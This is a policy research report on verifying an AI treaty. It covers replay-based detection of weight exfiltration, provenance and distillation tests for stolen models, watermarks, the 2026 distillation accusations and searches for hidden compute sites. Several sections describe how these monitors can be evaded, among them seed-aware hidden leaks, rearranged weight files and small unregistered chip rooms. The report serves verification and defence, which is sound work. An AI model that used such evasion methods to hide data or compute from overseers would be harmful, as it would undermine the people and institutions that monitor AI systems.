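Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, examined how such alarms accumulate over many answers. Across four models, between 0.4% and 1.75% of the tokens in honest runs failed to match. A verifier that required every token to match would therefore reject between 41% and 87% of honest answers. An alarm triggered by a single dangerous token went off in at least 98% of honest series of 250 answers, and it missed the simpler of two attacks completely. This result counts against the simplest alarm rule but not against Rinberg and colleagues' limit on leakage, because they had left open how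 a data center should combine the evidence.

The new test keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each answer, the verifier multiplies the score by a factor that is above 1 if the answer contains a suspiciously large mismatch and at most 1 otherwise. The alarm goes off at 200. The researchers set the factors so that, on average, honest traffic does not raise the score. The chance that honest traffic ever reaches 200 is then at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%, however long monitoring continues. Another 0.5% covers possible error in measuring the honest mismatch rate, so the limit on false alarms is 1%.

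In the experiments, no honest series set off this alarm. It caught the simpler attack every time, typically within 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seed was harder to catch. With Qwen3-32B, the test always caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token within 250 answers, but with Qwen3-30B it never caught a leak of 0.030, though longer monitoring might have. This harder case is the relevant one for a treaty, because the prover runs the data center and would normally know the seeds. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that the verifier may have to recalibrate the test when the software or the mix of requests changes.

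These papers, like *DiFR*, tested models with at most 32 billion weights, and Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote all three. Independent tests on a much larger model would therefore be valuable.

### From a tenth of a bit to a terabyte

Cankaya and colleagues apply the figure of 0.1 bits per token to a data center with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second:

- 200,000 × 2,000 = 400 million tokens per second
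- 400 million × 0.1 bits = 40 million bits per second, or 40 Mbit/s
- 8 × 10¹² bits (one terabyte) ÷ 40 million = 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days

This is a worst case in which every chip runs at full speed and every answer carries hidden data. The traffic would be more than twice Google's total in the 2025 figures used earlier. At Google's average of 62 tokens per second per chip, the same data center would need about 75 days to leak a terabyte. Without replay, leaking a terabyte would take about 20 minutes in the worst case.

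Leaked weights are mainly a danger to a company with an intruder on its servers. A state that cheats on a treaty in its own data center usually has the weights already and would be more interested in sending out a hidden model's answers. The state in the earlier example, which ran a stolen model at 10 billion tokens a day, would need less than 2 Mbit/s to do this, at two bytes per token. Even at Google's average speed, the data center could carry about two thirds of that. The state would still have to hide the roughly 2,300 chips running the model.

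Cankaya and colleagues think data hidden in answers would be by far the largest leak remaining after their gateway device cleaned up the traffic. By comparison, a prover that disguised messages as hardware failures could send only about 1,000 bits a day without exceeding the normal failure rate.

### Making inference repeatable

If the same weights, request and settings always produced the same tokens, the verifier wouldn't have to tolerate any mismatch. In September 2025, Thinking Machines described how to achieve this on fixed hardware. It replaced the kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip, with versions whose results don't depend on the batch size. DeepSeek released kernels of this kind with its V4 model in April 2026.

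Thinking Machines and DeepSeek reportedly use deterministic software in their own production training runs. Thinking Machines reportedly puts the overhead at 5%, and DeepSeek calls it minimal. Cankaya and colleagues take DeepSeek's release as evidence that the approach works at scale, though they describe the overhead as "supposedly minimal". The overhead may be higher when serving customers than in training, because the batch size changes constantly with demand. If it were also 5%, a data center with 200,000 chips would need about 10,000 more to produce the same output.

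Karvonen and colleagues doubt that exact matching will be enough in practice. They agree that it works if the model, software and chip stay the same, but commercial services often use a mix of chips and customized software, so they expect verifiers to still need statistical tests. Many services also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them. Karvonen and colleagues outline how a verifier could replay this process, but they did not test the method.

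Their objection is strongest when a verifier compares a whole fleet with one reference machine. A treaty could instead require the prover to record which chip, software and batch size it used, so the verifier could replay each sample under the same conditions. The verifier could do this on identical chips in the sealed room described earlier, or by imitating the chips' rounding in software. A fleet with five types of chip and four software versions might need up to 20 replay setups, and the two sides would have to update them whenever the software changed.

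Making nine tenths of a fleet's traffic exactly repeatable would cut the worst-case leak from 40 to 4 Mbit/s, at which rate leaking a terabyte would take 23 days. A cheater would then concentrate on the remaining tenth, so the verifier would have to check that part more closely.

### What a match proves

If enough tokens match under the recorded seed, the verifier has strong evidence that the declared weights, or weights very close to them, produced the answer. With exact replay, even a short mismatch would be a reason to investigate. The statistical tests require more text and leave some uncertainty about near copies.

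If the outputs don't match, inspectors still don't know which model ran, and they can't infer who trained the weights even from a full match. If a state steals an approved model and runs it unchanged, every token can match, because the stolen copy has the same weights as the original. A state could also distill a model, declare the result as its own and pass every replay. To catch the stolen model, the approved-model list would have to specify who may run each model. Catching the distilled model requires evidence of where it came from.

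## Whether the checks would catch a stolen or distilled model

A replay can confirm that a data center ran the model it declared, but it can't show how the owner got the weights. A state might run a stolen model unchanged, train it further first, or distill a model from the answers of a foreign developer's model. It might also have lawfully trained an equally capable model, and in that case any alarm about the model's origin would be false.

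### Four models and five checks

The table shows what each check would do with each of these models at a declared data center.

| Check | Stolen, unchanged | Stolen, then trained further | Distilled | Lawful, equally capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on traffic and memory | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Attestation with an approved-model list | Alarm if the original is not listed, or if the list names who may run it | Alarm, because it is not listed | Alarm, because it is not listed | Alarm until someone lists it |
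| Replay | Alarm if declared as another model | Alarm if declared as another model, but slight changes may escape | Alarm if declared as another model | Alarm if declared as another model |
| Capability test | Alarm above the limit | Alarm above the limit | Alarm above the limit | Alarm above the limit |
| Cap on chips | Fewer copies | Fewer copies | Fewer copies | Fewer copies |

Limits on traffic and memory don't show whose model is running, and they would do little to stop a thief from training a stolen model further. By the earlier figures, one of Lucid's 72-chip pods could train a trillion-weight model on another 10 billion tokens in about two and a half days.

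An unchanged stolen model passes attestation if the original is on the list, unless the list also names who may run each model. It fails if the developer never submitted the original. The other three models have new hashes, so each fails until someone lists it.

Replay exposes a false declaration, whatever the model's origin, but it does not flag a stolen or distilled model if the state declares the model it is really running. The hardest case is a slightly altered model declared as the original, which a statistical test might miss. An example is an approved model that someone has retrained to stop refusing dangerous requests.

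Capability tests and caps don't depend on a model's origin, so all five checks treat a distilled model the same as a lawful new model of equal ability. The approved-model list can keep both from running, but then someone has to decide which of them to admit.

### Getting onto the approved-model list

A state that wants to list a new model would have to show that it made the model. The natural evidence is a training history like the transcripts in Shavit's design, with hashes that the verifier received during the run. An honest developer can keep such a record, but a thief would have none unless it invented one.

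Suppose a developer saved 1,000 copies of the weights during the earlier run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors could start from one copy, repeat the training that followed, and check whether they get the next copy. Each stretch takes 1.2 × 10²³ operations, or three and a half days on 1,000 H100s, so they could repeat only a few. If the developer invented the training history, this check would fail on the stretch where the stolen weights first appear, but it might fail only there. In that case, inspectors who repeated ten stretches at random would have a 1% chance of including the false one. They would do better to compare every saved copy with the next, which takes far less computing, and then repeat the stretch where the weights or test scores change most.

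A thief who forges a training record for a stolen model also can't backdate the hashes submitted to the verifier to before the theft. The false record would have to account for 35,000 chips over 100 days, and network taps or inspections might show that those chips were doing other work.

If a thief has trained a stolen model further, the record of that later training is genuine, but it would have to start from finished weights, whereas a model trained from scratch starts from random numbers. The two sides could generate those starting numbers together, as Cankaya's gateway device does for packet headers, to prevent a developer from secretly starting with someone else's model. Many lawful developers start with an openly published model. They would have to name it, and the treaty body would check that it was on the list.

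A distilled model is harder to exclude because its recorded history can be entirely true. Any evidence of copying would be in the training data. Inspectors would have to read samples in a sealed room and judge where they came from, and even the developer might not know if it had bought the data or collected it from the web.

Existing models are also hard to check because their developers gave no hashes to a foreign verifier during training. States could admit all of these models, which would excuse past theft and distillation, or they could test the disputed ones for signs that they came from another model.

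### Comparing weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two sets of weights were trained from separate random starting values. Each layer of a model contains thousands of hidden units, each of which performs a small part of the calculation. Their order depends on the random starting values, so unit 17 in one model normally has nothing in common with unit 17 in another. If one model's weights were derived from the other's, the two units usually still resemble each other.

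The simplest version of the test measures how closely two model files match, then shuffles the units in one file 99 times and measures again after each shuffle. If the models were unrelated, the original order would give the best match only about once in 100 trials. A faster version pairs each unit with its closest counterpart in the other model and checks whether the pairs fall in the same order, which can produce much smaller probabilities without thousands of shuffles.

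Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 models that shared the design of the 7-billion-weight Llama. The tests identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. For the related pairs, the faster version gave probabilities too small for the computer to represent. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used for Llama 2 itself. Training a stolen trillion-weight model on that many tokens would take 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly half the threshold of 10²⁵ in the earlier example. Disguising a theft through further training would therefore take a lot of computation, and it might not work.

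The tests also correctly found no relationship between two models that the researchers had trained with the same design and data but from different random numbers.

Someone who knows about these tests can rearrange a model's file to defeat them without changing the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues built a more robust test, which also works on models of different designs. It gave values near zero for every related pair, even after they replaced one of a model's layers with a new one trained from scratch. On the 141 unrelated pairs, the values were spread about evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. But this version has no mathematical guarantee against false alarms, and they describe the adversary they simulated as only "somewhat strong."

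Even a clear result shows only that two models are related. It doesn't show which came first, and both may descend from a third model that its developer published. An accuser would need a dated hash to prove that it had its own weights before the suspect did.

### Comparing weights without handing them over

A victim of model theft will not want to send its weights to the state it suspects, and it doesn't need to if the copy is exact. Developers could register hashes of their models, including unreleased ones, with the treaty body, and any match at another country's data center would reveal the leak.

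For an altered copy, the test needs the weights of both models. The two sides could bring them to a sealed room like the one in Cankaya's design, run the comparison on clusters that each side trusts, and release a single bit indicating whether the models are related. The accused state would also need to show, by attestation or replay, that the weights it brought are the ones it uses.

The victim might not have to bring the whole file. Zhu and colleagues matched individual layers and worked out which layers of one Llama model had gone into two smaller ones. In a Llama model with 7 billion weights, the faster test uses about 45 million weights from one layer, less than 1% of the total. If the victim had earlier registered a separate hash for each layer, the clusters could confirm that the layer was genuine and that the victim had not copied it from the suspect after the dispute began. Each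 part of this procedure exists, but rival states would still have to try the whole procedure on large models before relying on it.

### Comparing outputs

If the suspect refuses to provide its weights, the victim can still compare the two models' answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) do this in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*. They send both models short random prompts whose continuation is hard to guess and count how often the models give the same next token. Suppose they agree on 50% of 1,000 prompts. The tester also compares the suspect model with several unrelated control models to see whether that rate is unusual. If the closest control agrees with the suspect model on only 35%, chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gap.

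Nikolić and colleagues tried this test on more than 600 published models with 30 million to 4 billion weights. It found 80 to 90% of the models that descended from another, and 90 to 95% of its positive results were correct. For a treaty body, the share of positive results that were correct would probably be lower, because few of the models it tested would be stolen and false alarms would make up more of the positives.

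Outputs can also mislead. Using a different measure of similarity, Zhu and colleagues found that CodeLlama, which descends from Llama 2, was less similar to Llama 2 than the first Llama was, even though the first Llama was trained separately. Nikolić and colleagues mostly assume that nobody is trying to evade the test. *Stemma* (2026) makes the same assumption for a method that uses access to the internals of the victim's model but only the text output of the suspect's. These tests are better for justifying a request to compare weights than for proving theft.

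### Traces of a teacher

Comparing weights doesn't reveal distillation. A student model trained from its own random starting weights counts as independent in Zhu and colleagues' tests, even if it was trained entirely on another model's answers. Researchers have instead looked for traces of the teacher model in the student's behavior.

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen et al., 2026) compares the suspect model with an earlier version of itself. The method collects answers from several possible teachers and measures how much better the later version predicts each teacher's text than the earlier version. The teacher whose text shows the largest improvement is the likely source. The method identified the right teacher for all 19 students the researchers distilled themselves. It also identified DeepSeek-R1, from ten candidates, as the teacher of all seven published models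 known to have learned from it.

Those tests assumed that one of the candidates was the teacher. Deciding whether distillation had happened at all was harder. A threshold set on the researchers' own students was right in only 54% of trials on the published models. Accuracy rose to 93% after they recalibrated it on other students of DeepSeek-R1. With their own students, accuracy was 61% when the calibration data included no students of the teacher in question, and the full test wrongly named a teacher in 5 of 19 cases. A treaty body would often face an unfamiliar teacher and so have none of its students to calibrate on.

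The method also depended on the teacher's written reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, the method never correctly identified it as the teacher. Companies that sell closed models often hide or shorten the reasoning, which makes distillation harder both to do and for outsiders to prove. A provider could give inspectors its full reasoning records, but a copier that never saw the reasoning could not have trained on it.

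*Poster* (Chen and Du, 2026) tests for distillation using the provider's logs. The test takes questions that the suspect model's owner sent to the teacher model and trains two groups of comparison models on them, one with the teacher's reasoning and the other with reference answers. If the suspect predicts the teacher's reasoning as well as the first group does, it probably learned from the teacher. Single questions barely distinguished the groups, but 500 questions together separated them completely. With 50 comparison models in each group, the test caught every distilled suspect at a false-alarm rate of about 2%.

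This was a preliminary study of one small teacher and one small student, and the suspects learned in the same way as the comparison models. A treaty body would also need comparison models that resembled the suspect, which would be expensive if the suspect had a trillion weights. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) proposes another method that needs the student's weights but not the teacher's weights or the training data, so it would suit a victim unwilling to share its model.

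### Watermarks that survive distillation

Providers can make distillation easier to detect by watermarking their models' text. A watermark uses a secret key to influence which of several plausible tokens a model picks, without noticeably changing the quality of the text. A student model trained on that text may learn a faint preference for the same choices. Xu and Robey (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, select tokens specifically to make later students easier to detect.

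*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, Meta, 2026) calculates how a small reference model would have to change to produce the suspect model's answers. It makes the same calculation for watermarked text from the teacher model, using the real key and a set of decoy keys. After removing the changes that unwatermarked models have in common, it checks which key's changes best match the suspect's. With 999 decoys, the real key would come first by luck once in 1,000 tests on average.

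The researchers distilled 1,200 students from one teacher. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the test detected 79% of them when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. The best earlier method detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. Compressing the student or training it with reinforcement learning did not remove the trace. Further training on unwatermarked text could weaken the trace in the student's answers, but the trace remained detectable in the weights. Treaty inspectors with access to the weights could therefore detect distillation better than a company that can only send the model questions.

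A thief could also distill a stolen model in private, which would leave no customer records to check. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) examines this case with a watermark built into the teacher model's weights. It reports that the detector flagged 79 to 81% of texts from a student trained on about 20 million tokens from a watermarked model, compared with about 1.4% of texts from students of an unwatermarked model.

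The watermarking experiments used small student models, with at most 8.2 billion weights in Chang and colleagues' case. Their default copier also did not know about the watermark. In a treaty, the victim would have to commit to its key before the test, or the accused state could claim that the victim had chosen a key to fit the results. Chang and colleagues report that Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models released since August 2026, so this evidence could exist only for recent copying.

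### Why distillation is harder to prove than theft

Two models trained separately should not share detailed patterns in their weights, so a match has few innocent explanations. Similar text can more easily arise innocently, because people post AI answers on websites, paste them into code and sell collections of them as training data. A model trained on this material could pick up another model's traces, including its watermark, even if the developer never contacted that model's owner.

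A positive test doesn't show that the student got much of its ability from the teacher. In one of Rawat and colleagues' experiments, the right teacher was identifiable after the student had trained on only 32 of its answers. A developer could also train a student on answers from a model that had itself learned from another model.

A treaty would also have to specify when distillation is a violation, which takes more definitions than it does for theft of weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, which leading companies apply to their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but objects to competitors doing this without permission. The treaty would have to say whose permission is needed, whether public text counts, and how much copying is too much.

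### The accusations of 2026

Accusations against Chinese companies show what evidence of distillation looks like in practice. In February, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and collected its models' answers, according to Just Security. Anthropic published its own report later that month. In April, the White House accused entities based mainly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, it immediately faced similar accusations, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*.

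On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They alleged that the six firms had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, the agencies called these campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. They also said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

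China's Commerce Ministry called the US claims groundless and described distillation as "a common practice" that American companies also use, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry therefore disputes both the facts and the idea that distillation is wrong. Inspectors could help establish the facts, but governments would have to negotiate a rule on distillation.

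Anthropic's February report contains the most specific public figures. It says that three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

| Company | Exchanges | Tokens, if an exchange averaged 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 13 billion |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 3.4 billion |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 150 million |

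The token figures are rough because Anthropic did not publish an average length. If they are about right, MiniMax collected more than the 10 billion tokens used to adapt a 100-billion-weight model in the earlier example, and DeepSeek collected less than a fiftieth of that. A small set could still be valuable. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to write out step-by-step reasoning and to grade answers, and both kinds of output can help train a reasoning model.

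Anthropic attributed the campaigns using internet addresses, request metadata, and in some cases reports from other companies. It says the metadata led to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The report gives totals and describes these methods, but it includes no logs that an outsider could check. AP reported that the September advisory had more detail than earlier American accusations. The details in the press were mostly about how the firms got access, for example through a gray market of resellers known as "transfer stations" (CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*).

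This evidence is stronger on who asked the questions than on whether the answers were used to train a particular model. Chinese researchers also use American models through foreign resellers for ordinary work, as MacCarthy notes, so access alone is weak evidence of distillation. Anthropic's case against MiniMax comes closest to linking the questions to a model's training. Anthropic says it detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and that the timing fit MiniMax's public plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. But Anthropic's report describes no test of the finished Chinese models for traces of Claude.

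The agencies' statement may not be fully independent of the companies' claims. MacCarthy wrote in July, before the advisory, that American authorities had "accepted and amplified" industry reports of theft. However, the agencies could have intelligence they can't publish. Anthropic has since attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, but the public disclosures don't measure how much China's AI industry depends on distillation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The public record makes it likely that large campaigns took place, but it doesn't establish that they were the core of anyone's strategy.

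A treaty could improve on this by having providers commit to their logs daily and open the relevant entries in a sealed room in a dispute. Inspectors could run a test like Chen and Du's on those entries and the suspect's weights. They would also want records from resellers or cloud companies, in case the provider had committed to false entries.

Some of this testing can begin without a treaty, because Chinese developers have usually published their weights. Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, applied their method to DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI's o1 ranked near the top of the possible teachers, but so did QwQ-32B-Preview, a model from Alibaba. When they tested Alibaba's later QwQ-32B, the best match was DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese model, by a wider margin. They describe both results as preliminary.

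## What escapes at undeclared and suspect sites

Network taps, replay and approved-model lists work only at data centers the prover has declared. A state that runs a stolen model anywhere else avoids all of them. The verifier therefore also has to make sure that no undeclared site exists, which Baker and colleagues call subgoal 2B.

A hidden training run is hard to keep small. The trillion-weight run in the earlier example used 35,000 chips, which would draw about 49 megawatts at one site. A state could spread the work over many small sites connected by the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) simulated this and estimated that a leading model would take tens of thousands of sites. Technicians would have to visit each one, and an inspector who found one site might trace its traffic to the others. The simulation's results are extrapolated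 from much smaller experiments, and MIRI had not yet published the full report when it summarized them in April.

Copies of a model that only answer requests don't need to communicate with each other. A state that wanted 10 billion tokens a day from a stolen model could divide the 2,300 chips it would need among about 145 rooms. An inspector who found one room would have no data link to follow to the other 144, although the rooms might share a supplier or a repair crew.

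### One copy at the registration threshold

MIRI's draft treaty would require owners to register any cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI put the cost of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025 and compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Since April 2026, the draft has also covered clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over a network. An informal summary from May includes only the computing threshold.

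MIRI added the memory threshold to make hidden training harder, but it also limits hidden inference. *Article II* of If Anyone Builds It defines an H100-equivalent by arithmetic speed alone. Under the old rule, that measure let an owner leave 107 of Nvidia's H20 chips unregistered. At 96 gigabytes each, those chips could hold ten copies of a one-terabyte model. The new rule allows only 13 unregistered H20s, enough for one copy.

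One copy also fits on 16 H100s, which are exactly at the threshold and so need no registration. A trillion weights at 8 bits take up 1,000 of their 1,280 gigabytes of memory, leaving the rest for conversations in progress. At a tenth of their top speed, the chips process about 800 tokens per second, or 69 million a day.

That is enough to keep 16 agents working around the clock at 50 tokens per second each. It would also cover the military hacking team in the earlier example, with an average of almost 7,000 tokens for each of its 10,000 daily requests. Whether this is dangerous depends on how capable the model is. The same chips could also adapt a 100-billion-weight model in about 11 days by training it on 10 billion tokens of another model's answers. This would take 6 × 10²¹ operations, which is below the 10²² threshold for monitoring in MIRI's draft.

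The 16 chips would need about 600 years to train a trillion-weight model from scratch, and five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, the limit above which the draft bans training altogether. One copy also could not support an economy or a large research program. At this speed, matching Google's 2025 traffic would take about 230,000 copies, and running Anthropic's 30,000 agents would take almost 1,900.

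One reader of the draft thought the threshold of 16 H100s was too strict. He calculated that they would need almost 2,000 years to match the largest current training run, and proposed allowing about 64. MIRI replied that its limit on training was far below the size of that run. Neither considered inference, for which 64 H100s could run at least four unregistered copies of the model instead of one. Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem, because the same model compressed to 4 bits per weight fits on seven H100s.

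### How much computing might go unmonitored

Nobody knows how much AI computing a state could hide. The lowest published estimate is 0.1% of the world's AI computing, the optimistic end of an 80% range in Plan A that extends to 1.4%. The range comes from a model in which China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement and the United States carries out the plan competently. The model counts the diversion as successful if the United States gets no unambiguous evidence of it. Plan A says that members of its team had different intuitions about hidden projects and that the team remains very uncertain.

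*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* assumes that a developer might hide 5% of its own computing. This is a round number for testing verification methods, not a calculated estimate. The paper cites intelligence agencies' counts of hidden assets such as tanks and warheads, which had a median error of 15%. That error does not measure how much states managed to hide, because agencies can also overcount. The author expects chips to be easier to count than missiles, but still doubts that anyone could tell whether China had diverted 5% of its total.

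The table applies these percentages to the chip counts used earlier (20.2 million worldwide, 1.12 million in China and roughly 15 million in the United States) and treats every chip as an H100.

| Hidden share | Chips | Copies of a one-terabyte model | Time to train a trillion-weight model at one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the world's | 20,000 | 1,260 | 173 days |
| 5% of China's | 56,000 | 3,500 | 62 days |
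| 15% of China's | 168,000 | 10,500 | 21 days |
| 1.4% of the world's | 283,000 | 17,700 | 12 days |
| 5% of America's | 750,000 | 47,000 | 5 days |

The choice of estimate doesn't matter for a small team of hackers, who need only one copy of the model. Even 10 billion tokens a day would use only about a ninth of the chips in the top row. The choice matters more for a secret research program the size of Anthropic's, which would need about 30,000 chips at 50 tokens per second each. The top row has too few chips for that, but every other row has enough. Every row also has enough chips for the training run, but a site with 20,000 chips draws 28 megawatts, and intelligence agencies would have a good chance of finding it.

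If the hidden percentage stays the same, the number of hidden chips will grow with the world's stock. A commenter on Plan A put the plan's median estimate for a secret project at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than all the chips attributed to China in the count above. According to the reply, this figure did not yet allow for detection. One of the planners also suggested that 100,000 hidden chips would bring little strategic advantage while both countries had huge declared data centers, but might bring much more if governments had dismantled the chip industry.

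Better software could also make a hidden stock more valuable. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that if researchers discovered extremely efficient methods, the American and Chinese governments could each run many superhuman systems without the other knowing.

Smuggling gives some idea of how well governments track chips today. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 in breach of US export rules, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing, twice the top of Plan A's range. Public allegations account for nearly 300,000 of the H100-equivalents, and courts have not yet ruled on most of those allegations. Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling is detected, and considered rates from 10% to 80%.

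A treaty might do better, because it would register chips and China would have agreed to help. Many smuggled chips may also be in commercial data centers that China would declare. But the Plan A estimate of 0.1% depends on tracing chips through supply chains, and the smuggling record suggests that it is optimistic.

### Looking for hidden sites

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten ways to detect forbidden training runs and data centers, and describes a way to evade each one. It leaves unauthorized inference to future work. Most of the methods would still help with inference, since they are designed to detect chips, buildings and purchases, regardless of what the chips are used for.

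Chip tracking is the most promising place to start because few factories make advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if a treaty controlled all new production, verifiers would have to find hidden capacity only once, when the agreement began. They report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. Epoch AI worked from public sources, and a treaty would also give inspectors company records. Even then, inspectors may know who bought a chip but not where it is. Epoch AI describes a cloud company that had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found about 86,000 when it checked the company's sites.

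Satellites can find large sites. The best commercial images show details less than a meter across, including the cooling equipment that distinguishes data centers from most other buildings. Thermal cameras may also help, because a busy data center can stay at nearly the same temperature all day. But Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to show whether a data center is used for AI, and may not always distinguish a data center from a factory. They also mention existing methods for detecting underground construction.

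Recent work has tested satellites on real data centers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that images provide an independent check on permits and company statements, and recommends them as one tool among several for verifying agreements. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI uses images of cooling equipment to estimate a site's size, but warned that its estimate of cooling capacity can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Epoch AI also said that some sites are too obscure for it to find, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of AI computing.

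Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable, but that the search becomes intractable as the threshold falls. Ten thousand H100s draw about 14 megawatts. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 known data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is few enough for analysts to examine one by one. By contrast, sixteen H100s draw about 22 kilowatts and could be in almost any office building.

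Power records have the same weakness. Economists have compared China's electricity use with its reported growth to check whether the growth was exaggerated, and a verifier could look for buildings that use more power than their stated business needs. Wasil and colleagues think such measurements may reveal only large violations. A room with 16 H100s uses about 16,000 kilowatt-hours a month, roughly as much as 18 American homes. Customs and bank records also reveal bulk purchases more readily than small ones. The chips for one room cost no more than a university laboratory might spend, whereas the chips for 145 rooms would cost more than $70 million.

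People may be the best source of information about small sites. Wasil and colleagues point to the American program that pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties in securities cases. Three people shared $83 million after they reported Merrill Lynch, which settled for $415 million. Wasil and colleagues also suggest interviewing staff regularly in person, because a state could try to stop them from contacting the verifier.

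The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know about the project. If each person had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of a leak that year would be about 10% with ten people. With 145 rooms of three people each, or 435 people, it would be almost 99%. These figures are illustrative, and a state would choose people it trusted, but they suggest that informants are more likely to expose a large network than a single room.

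Governments would also want sources of information that don't depend on the other side's cooperation. The Institute for Progress recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI computing. MIRI's draft would commit both the United States and China to doing this and forbid them from interfering with each other's efforts.

### What earlier inspection regimes suggest

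In June 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of Uppsala University in Sweden published *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, which compares 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the countries inspected each other in 95% of cases. In treaties with more members, an international organization supplied the inspectors in 47% of cases.

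International organizations used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries that inspected each other. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, keeps cameras and seals in place at declared nuclear sites. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty with many members should rely mainly on continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud services, with visits to investigate anything unusual.

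The comparison shows what negotiators chose, not how well it worked, and it came out of a two-day research event. For hidden inference, the larger problem is that cameras and seals only monitor places an inspector already knows about. The network that monitors for nuclear tests can detect undeclared ones because explosions shake the ground thousands of kilometers away, but a room with 16 chips produces no comparable signal.

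If the first AI treaty were between the United States and China, two-country treaties would be the closer precedent. All ten clauses in the data that protect surveillance by satellites and other national means come from two-country treaties, as do all seven bans on concealment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend also protecting such surveillance in an AI treaty with more countries, which would be new.

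### Getting to a suspect site

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a place where one party suspects a violation. MIRI's draft borrows the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its summary describes visits to "covered facilities", which would seem to leave out sites below the registration threshold, but according to the April post, inspectors would also visit suspected small sites. The final text would have to specify whether those sites are included.

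Politics may also prevent an inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that states have not used formal challenge inspections against a violator with a powerful patron. They propose that certain anomalies in computing data automatically trigger an inspection, so that no government has to make the accusation. In a treaty between the United States and China, the suspect would be a great power. MIRI's draft requires an executive council to approve challenge inspections unanimously, and at first the council would consist of only those two countries. Unless the final text made an exception, either could block an inspection of its own territory. Automatic triggers would avoid this veto, but a small room of computers might never produce the anomalies needed to trigger an inspection.

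Inspections are also scarce. The New START nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia provided for 18 a year. If an AI treaty allowed the same number, and intelligence agencies had identified 200 equally plausible sites of which only one was a real violation, inspectors would have a 9% chance of visiting the right one in a year. A good informant would improve those odds more than a few extra visits would.

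### What inspectors could establish on arrival

Inspectors could count the chips, calculate their total memory and compare their serial numbers with the treaty's registry. Having more than 16 H100s in one room would break the registration rule in MIRI's draft, whatever the chips were running. A smaller group could still include chips with missing or false serial numbers, which could show that someone had diverted them from the declared stock.

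The electricity supply would show how much equipment the room could run, and past bills might show when it ran. A steady 22 kilowatts for six months would be consistent with 16 chips in constant use, but would not show whether they had been used for inference or for training a small model.

Stored weights would be the most useful find, because inspectors could hash the file, compare the hash with the treaty's list, and test whether the weights came from a stolen model. But the owner might encrypt the weights before letting inspectors in, or remove them, since a one-terabyte file fits on a portable drive. A delay of a few days, or even hours, could give the owner enough time. MIRI's draft gives a state five days to answer a formal inquiry, so inspectors would need a faster procedure for access.

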